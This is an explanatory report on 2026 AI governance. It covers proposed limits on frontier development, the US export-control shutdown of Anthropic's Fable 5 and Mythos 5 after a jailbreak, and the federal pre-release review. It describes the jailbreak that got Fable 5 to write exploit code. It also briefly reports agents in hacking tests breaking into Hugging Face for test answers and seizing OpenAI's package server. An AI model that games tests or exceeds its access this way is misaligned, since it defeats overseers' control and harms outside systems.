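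Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland welcomes the idea but thinks even this is too short, and would prefer to limit the computing power companies spend on AI research.

The 14-day rule does not cover work on alignment, security or safety, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Those decisions are open to argument, because an engineer who uses a new model to improve the code that trains other models might be making them safer, more capable or both. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check whether the company follows the rule. METR's staff might be able to, if their access covers employees' day-to-day use of a new model.

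### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI proposed a limit on development that all the leading companies would share. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the idea on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He suggested measuring models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word). They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss, also called log-perplexity. A lower loss means better predictions. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally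 likely tokens.

Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they have reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. This limit would apply long before a release. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

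Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a broader version of the proposal on 30 November. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it became too much smarter than people. They said there should be limits on that gap, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

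NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a statement that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were following comparable standards. KTVU reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra that month after its researchers raised safety concerns.

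Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman's essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. The essay also gives governments no specific role. Amodei would put these decisions into law, while Altman has said companies can start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. A voluntary agreement could begin sooner, but its members would judge one another's compliance while competing for the same customers.

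Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

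| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan works for a competitor, but Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity does not capture improvements made after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies with different data.

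Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. If the rewards in reinforcement learning are badly designed, models can learn to pursue a high score by any available means. Something close to this happened when agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. The prototype was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, and differed partly in its training for persistence and teamwork. Both models might have fallen on the same side of a limit based on perplexity alone.

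Kaplan would combine capability tests on fully trained models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside evaluators working inside the company, and a wait before a new model helps build its successor. This combination would be harder to game than a single number. It would also require more judgment about when a company had to stop, and Kaplan and Pachocki had not yet agreed on who should decide that.

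## The US government forces two Anthropic models offline

In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The Commerce Department had already done something similar in June, when it used export controls against two of Anthropic's own models. Customers everywhere lost access the same evening.

### How Amazon's findings reached officials

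Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to Project Glasswing's partners. Fable 5 went on general release. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor its conversations, and if a request looks dangerous, a weaker model called Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that people would probably find some jailbreaks, and that it aimed to make them narrow or very expensive to produce. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American and British government testers, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide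 range of hacking abilities.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a weaker claim from another source close to the company, that officials had known the release date and had not objected.

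Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to point out software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy did so that day, adding that other developers' frontier models worried him too. At least five other companies also contacted officials.

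Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also supplied much of Anthropic's computing. It is unclear whether Jassy expected the government to act against Fable 5, a step that could have hurt Amazon's investment. Amazon affected the release without using votes or contract terms, because it had a worrying test result and could reach senior officials.

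Those officials already had doubts about Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

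### The order of 12 June

There are conflicting accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Washington time that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote the next day that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic's executives argued on the phone that the jailbreak method was simple and worked on other companies' models too.

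Bessent and other officials decided to cut off access and Trump approved, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a government licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported.

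The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Checking each account holder would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for customers, points out that companies had built the models into internal tools and automated agents, which foreign employees might use without logging in to Anthropic. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

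Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew that an order about foreigners would do it. Officials had asked for a complete withdrawal before they sent the letter, which supports this claim. No law plainly allowed them to take an AI model away from Americans, but export law arguably allowed them to restrict foreigners' access.

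### Negotiations and the return of the models

Sacks wrote on 13 June that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. The next day more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift it immediately. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic and many outside experts consider impossible with current methods.

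By 18 June the two sides were reportedly working on a deal. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. About 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier that month. Partners abroad still had to wait, and Fable 5 remained offline.

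In April, Anthropic had chosen Mythos Preview's users itself, with some advice from security agencies. Lutnick now controlled the list and reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says the classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's post does not include CAISI's test results. If CAISI's praise covers the old safeguards too, it weakens the department's own case for the emergency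 order.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune (2026)). The withdrawal letter cited promises by Anthropic to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos, as Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In its own post, Anthropic listed four commitments in more detail:

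- **Testing before release.** Government evaluators get early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's staff will help them with the tests.
- **Sharing information.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
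- **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

The promises apply to every future frontier model Anthropic builds, although a new classifier had already dealt with Amazon's finding. They do not say that Anthropic must wait for approval if government testers dislike a model. However, Commerce can reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, found no defined criteria or procedure for doing so. Commerce gave up the order but could still credibly threaten any release it opposed.

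### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually publishes rules specifying which goods and technologies need a licence. BIS can act more quickly and privately by sending one company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular kind of transaction without prior public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. It had never issued a letter as broad as the one it sent to Anthropic.

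The letter relied on two powers, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the power against every foreign person worldwide. Because the power is aimed at military-intelligence users in particular countries, it does not obviously justify cutting off, for example, a Canadian law firm.

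Even with both powers, the government needs an export to control. Sending technology out of the country is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign. If Anthropic gave a copy of a model's weights to a Canadian engineer on a temporary work visa in San Francisco, the law could treat it as an export to Canada.

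Fable 5's customers use the model remotely and never receive its weights. BIS stated in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and all three opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would bring remote access under export controls. The bill would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

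Commerce could argue that access gives the technology away gradually through distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives a good reply. The deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form of an ordinary program, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. So access is not normally an export just because someone could extract the technology with enough effort.

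Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers Commerce a more promising argument. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of these items are hacking tools. A model's answer might therefore be controlled technology if it helped someone build such a tool. But this argument would cover only dangerous answers, while the letter restricted the models themselves. It would justify a complete ban only if Fable 5's safeguards could not keep those answers from foreigners, which was disputed.

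Three days after the order, and before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, because courts have treated published code as speech. The government's case looks strongest for employees who handle the weights and weakest for ordinary customers, who made up nearly everyone affected by the shutdown.

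### Notice, reasons and appeal

Anthropic received a binding order little more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call its source described. The letter mentioned the risk of foreign military-intelligence use but did not explain how the models created it. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, so it had to work out which report had prompted the order.

The letter included instructions for applying for a licence, but Anthropic would have to apply to the department that had just imposed the ban. On 18 June a bipartisan group of four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 law, whether other public models had the same abilities,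 and who would decide when access could be restored.

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion, a start-up that makes technology for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion had employees in Canada and said Fable 5 was integral to its platform. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 law. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a judge no longer had an urgent reason to settle the matter. In August, five senators were still asking the administration how a company could challenge such a restriction.

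### An emergency measure or leverage

Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly", and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Officials had a reasonable case for acting. A company with billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic told them that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic had spent two months saying that the abilities they guarded were too dangerous for general release. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, attackers could have used it every day the model stayed online. A mistaken shutdown would be expensive, but the government could reverse it. Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, writes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that a frontier model is exactly the kind of civilian and military technology that export controls exist to govern.

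The technical evidence supports Anthropic. In its tests, every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. An official told Axios that other developers' models were not national security threats because they did not reach Mythos's level. That doesn't answer Anthropic's point that the jailbreak had not unlocked anything at Mythos's level either.

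Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, though Anthropic says nobody raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. One official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. That security concern would be a reason to delay any model with Mythos's abilities, however good its safeguards, and a classifier would not address it.

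Critics suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models without certain limits, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Only Anthropic received such a letter, although its competitors' models could produce the same results as the jailbreak. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

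Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, which would be odd if the aim was to cripple Anthropic. Officials also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model that month, so their worries extended beyond Anthropic. Most likely the alarm was real, but officials who already distrusted Anthropic were more willing to act on thin evidence. They gained leverage, whether or not they had sought it. Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing less than two weeks before it lost its best product, so it had good reason to accept terms that it might have resisted in a slower negotiation.

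On the day of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In June, CAISI tested the disputed safeguards only after the government had banned the model. A law could still allow for emergencies, for instance by letting officials suspend a model for a few days while CAISI tested it and the company saw the evidence.

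Officials would also need a way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks would be scored on how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. But the companies drafting the scale would also be judged by it, so the government might want its own testers to assign the scores.

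## The voluntary federal review and the delayed release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review in which developers can show the government their most capable models before release. The order gives officials no new power to license those models. The detailed rules were not due until August, so OpenAI and the government had to improvise when GPT-5.6 was ready to launch in June, and the public got the model 13 days later than OpenAI had planned.

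### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the review. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can attack and defend computer systems. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

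The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from general release. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September. There is no timetable for general release after that. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the partners' early access could last indefinitely, and that a developer and the government might never release the model to anyone else. The article also cites reports that the original plan was for 90 days, and that cutting this to 30 was critical to gaining the industry's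 support.

Section 3 of the order sets a threshold for entering the review, but it does not set a standard for passing, a consequence for a model that worries officials, a deadline for general release or an appeal process. Under section 5, nobody can go to court to enforce the order against the government, so a developer that had waited two months could not sue over the 30-day limit.

Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from citing section 3 as the source of such a power, but it does not ban licensing. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. Commerce could therefore act against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the text of the order, even if developers had understood it to promise otherwise.

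The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists ways the review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The order's own benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not cross the threshold. The briefing also warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal computer systems would give attackers a reason to target those systems.

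### GPT-5.6 in Washington

OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release the model at first only to partners the government had approved. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios's source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and said this approach was now normal for "models of that caliber".

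Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about the request on Wednesday 24 June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which summarises reporting by The Information, Altman wrote in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials, but no single office could give final approval. After the memo, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Altman and warned OpenAI not to go ahead without the agreement of more agencies.

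The limited release began on 26 June with three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol was the most capable. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the first users as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI told officials who they were. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe something closer to approval. OpenAI told them that it had sent names to officials and received feedback, and that the government had cleared the first users.

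OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It said it was accepting a short delay as the best route to a general release within weeks. In a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

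Test results also supported OpenAI's case. Sol had not reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for releasing Sol in phases. But Altman had written on X that OpenAI was planning an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. The phased release seems to have been the government's idea, which OpenAI presented partly as its own caution.

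During the limited release, CAISI examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Late that night, OpenAI announced a general release for Thursday 9 July. A White House official disputed the source's description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

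The official described the law correctly, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But the statement is hard to accept as an account of those two weeks. White House offices had asked OpenAI to hold back the general release, a cabinet secretary had told it to get more agencies to agree, and OpenAI had changed its plans.

It is difficult to tell what the delay achieved. In *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its announcement of the general release, OpenAI wrote that expert organisations and trusted partners had helped it test and strengthen the safeguards during the preview. Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but OpenAI did not separate improvements made during the preview from earlier ones. It also did not mention government clearance or describe what CAISI had found. The 13-day delay was probably worthwhile if the extra testing fixed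 even one serious weakness, but outsiders cannot know whether it did without seeing the results.

A review of releases can also miss what happens during internal testing. The limited release began on the same day that agents in an internal hacking test took control of OpenAI's package server, about two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The executive order lets a developer show officials an unfinished model, but it does not provide for government supervision of how the company trains or tests it.

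### The unpublished framework

The White House met its 1 August deadline for the framework but did not publish it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Microsoft among them, and *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* lists Meta. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open models, also sent staff, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

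Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people briefed by officials or companies. They told Axios that a covered model must be closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. "National security risks" sounds broader than the hacking ability that the order directed the NSA to measure, so a developer could not safely assume that only hacking counts.

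During the 30-day review, the developer or the government would have to store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The framework would also limit employees' access, but Axios did not specify whether this meant the government's employees or the developer's. Limiting government employees' access would protect the developer's secrets, whereas limiting the developer's employees would mean the federal government was restricting how a company uses its own model internally.

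Officials from several agencies will take part in each review, with no single office in charge. This could prevent one official from blocking a model out of spite, but it could also leave other developers seeking several approvals, as OpenAI did in June. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release. Reviewers would then test something similar to what customers will use, but after developers have made most of their decisions about training.

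The exclusion of open models is the most surprising part of the framework, which reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. A check before release would seem especially useful for these models, because nobody can recall published weights. But many of the most capable open models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. Reviewing only American models could slow American developers without keeping similar models away from attackers.

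Officials told companies that they might add open models later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the week before the briefing. The timing is suspicious, but it does not show that Huang asked for open models to be excluded.

Mitchell reports two defences of the secrecy: national security, and that the framework is still changing. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and the White House did not claim otherwise. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios. Officials nevertheless told companies that they planned a public event that month to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

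Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people demand federal records. Hammond argued that agencies' final decisions are "textbook public records". Another group, Protect Democracy, made its own request and sued on 1 September. It wanted the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

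### Astra, Carbon and Fable 5.2

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, was the first well-known model to go through a review after August. Altman confirmed that the government had examined it before release. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, he said that taking part was not mandatory, "but we of course did it". He called the process productive.

In his remarks, Altman did not say how long officials had Astra, what they found or whether they asked for changes. The public therefore learned less about this review than about the review of GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks and had not given GPT-5.6 that rating.

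Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and gave it only to selected cybersecurity specialists. Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026) reports that Google was taking part in the voluntary federal programme and planned to add other trusted partners gradually. On ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's agents had been taking before the Hugging Face breach, Carbon scored 54.8% with its safeguards off. OpenAI had reported 33.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with six hours per task, but the two companies may have run the test differently.

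Google made Carbon generally available on 10 November, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. The limited release had lasted 13 days, as long as GPT-5.6's. Google may have chosen this arrangement itself, since companies had their own reasons to let defenders use a model first. Still, OpenAI had accepted a limited release in June as an unwelcome exception, and by November it looked like an ordinary way to launch a model that is good at hacking.

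Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The company's situation differed from its rivals' because it had promised government evaluators early access in June. If Fable 5.2 was a big enough advance for that promise to apply, Anthropic was committed to letting the government test it, whether or not the company had joined the August framework.

Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish review results or disclose that a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't count how many reviews have taken place. If nothing is disclosed about a model, there may have been no review, officials may have found nothing, or they may have found a problem that the company then fixed.

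### The agencies that test models

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It gets access to models through agreements with developers. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST test major new models before and after their public release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Commerce announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It also reports that some officials at the time wanted a system that gave the government first access to new models but did not let it block them.

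Such an agreement can give CAISI a great deal of information, including early versions of a model and its safeguards, but no veto. If CAISI finds a flaw, it can tell the developer but cannot require a fix. It can also tell Lutnick, whose department administers export controls, so its findings carry more weight than the agreements alone would give them.

Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry on an unsigned tracking site, attributes the instruction to officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The order gave CAISI no new money and relies on funds that Congress has already approved. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order also leaves unclear what resources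 the benchmarking will need.

The NSA has the more powerful role under the order, because its director decides which models count as covered. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that this puts intelligence and cyber-defence agencies in charge and gives only a supporting role to NIST, where the government's established model testers work. It argues that Congress should give CAISI the lead in evaluating models.

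It makes sense to involve the NSA because it knows how skilled attackers work and can compare a model's results with classified information. But the agency also has a stake in the outcome, since the government wants frontier models for its own national security work. A model that can break into well-protected systems could be valuable to an intelligence agency for the same reason it is dangerous in other hands. An NSA official might sincerely conclude that such a model should stay with the government and a few partners for longer, but that conclusion would be more credible from a civilian reviewer with no use for the model.

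CISA, which protects civilian government systems and critical infrastructure, may be too weak to balance the NSA. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the administration cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, but it is not a regulator, and American developers give it access by choice. Its testers and CAISI's both attacked Fable 5's safeguards before release. Like CAISI, the institute can warn a developer but cannot stop a launch. A developer has less to fear from disagreeing with the institute, however, because it has no parent department that can cut off an American company's customers overnight, as CAISI does.

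The August framework could affect the British institute's access. In October, Conner listed as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Axios also found it unclear whether an allied government could be a trusted partner. If it cannot, developers would lose a second group of government testers at the stage when a finding is most useful. Altman has said that working closely with the institutes in both countries will become more important.

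### Whether the review is a licence

An ordinary licensing law forbids an activity until an agency permits it. The agency has to apply known standards, and a company it turns down can usually appeal. The federal review has none of these features on paper. The dispute is over whether companies need permission in practice.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But he argues that together the administration's steps let the president set the standards for a new model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. He says companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the export-control order.

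Conner's main fear is abuse. He gives hypothetical examples. The administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model while a rival in which the president's family had invested released its own, or demand that a model express certain political views. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to provide a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and review by the courts.

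Other critics come from the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation on 26 June, argued that the order had created an involuntary approval system. It complained more sharply that nobody knew how to get approval, and that even the administration did not seem to know what safeguards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result looked more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules.

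The charge fits GPT-5.6 well. Officials reviewed the customers, OpenAI waited, and people on both sides of the process talked about approval. The charge is harder to prove for later models. Astra came out despite its Critical rating, and Carbon reached the public within two weeks of its announcement. Seeing whether a developer suffered for releasing a model over officials' objections would settle the question, but OpenAI and Google cooperated, so their releases do not show this.

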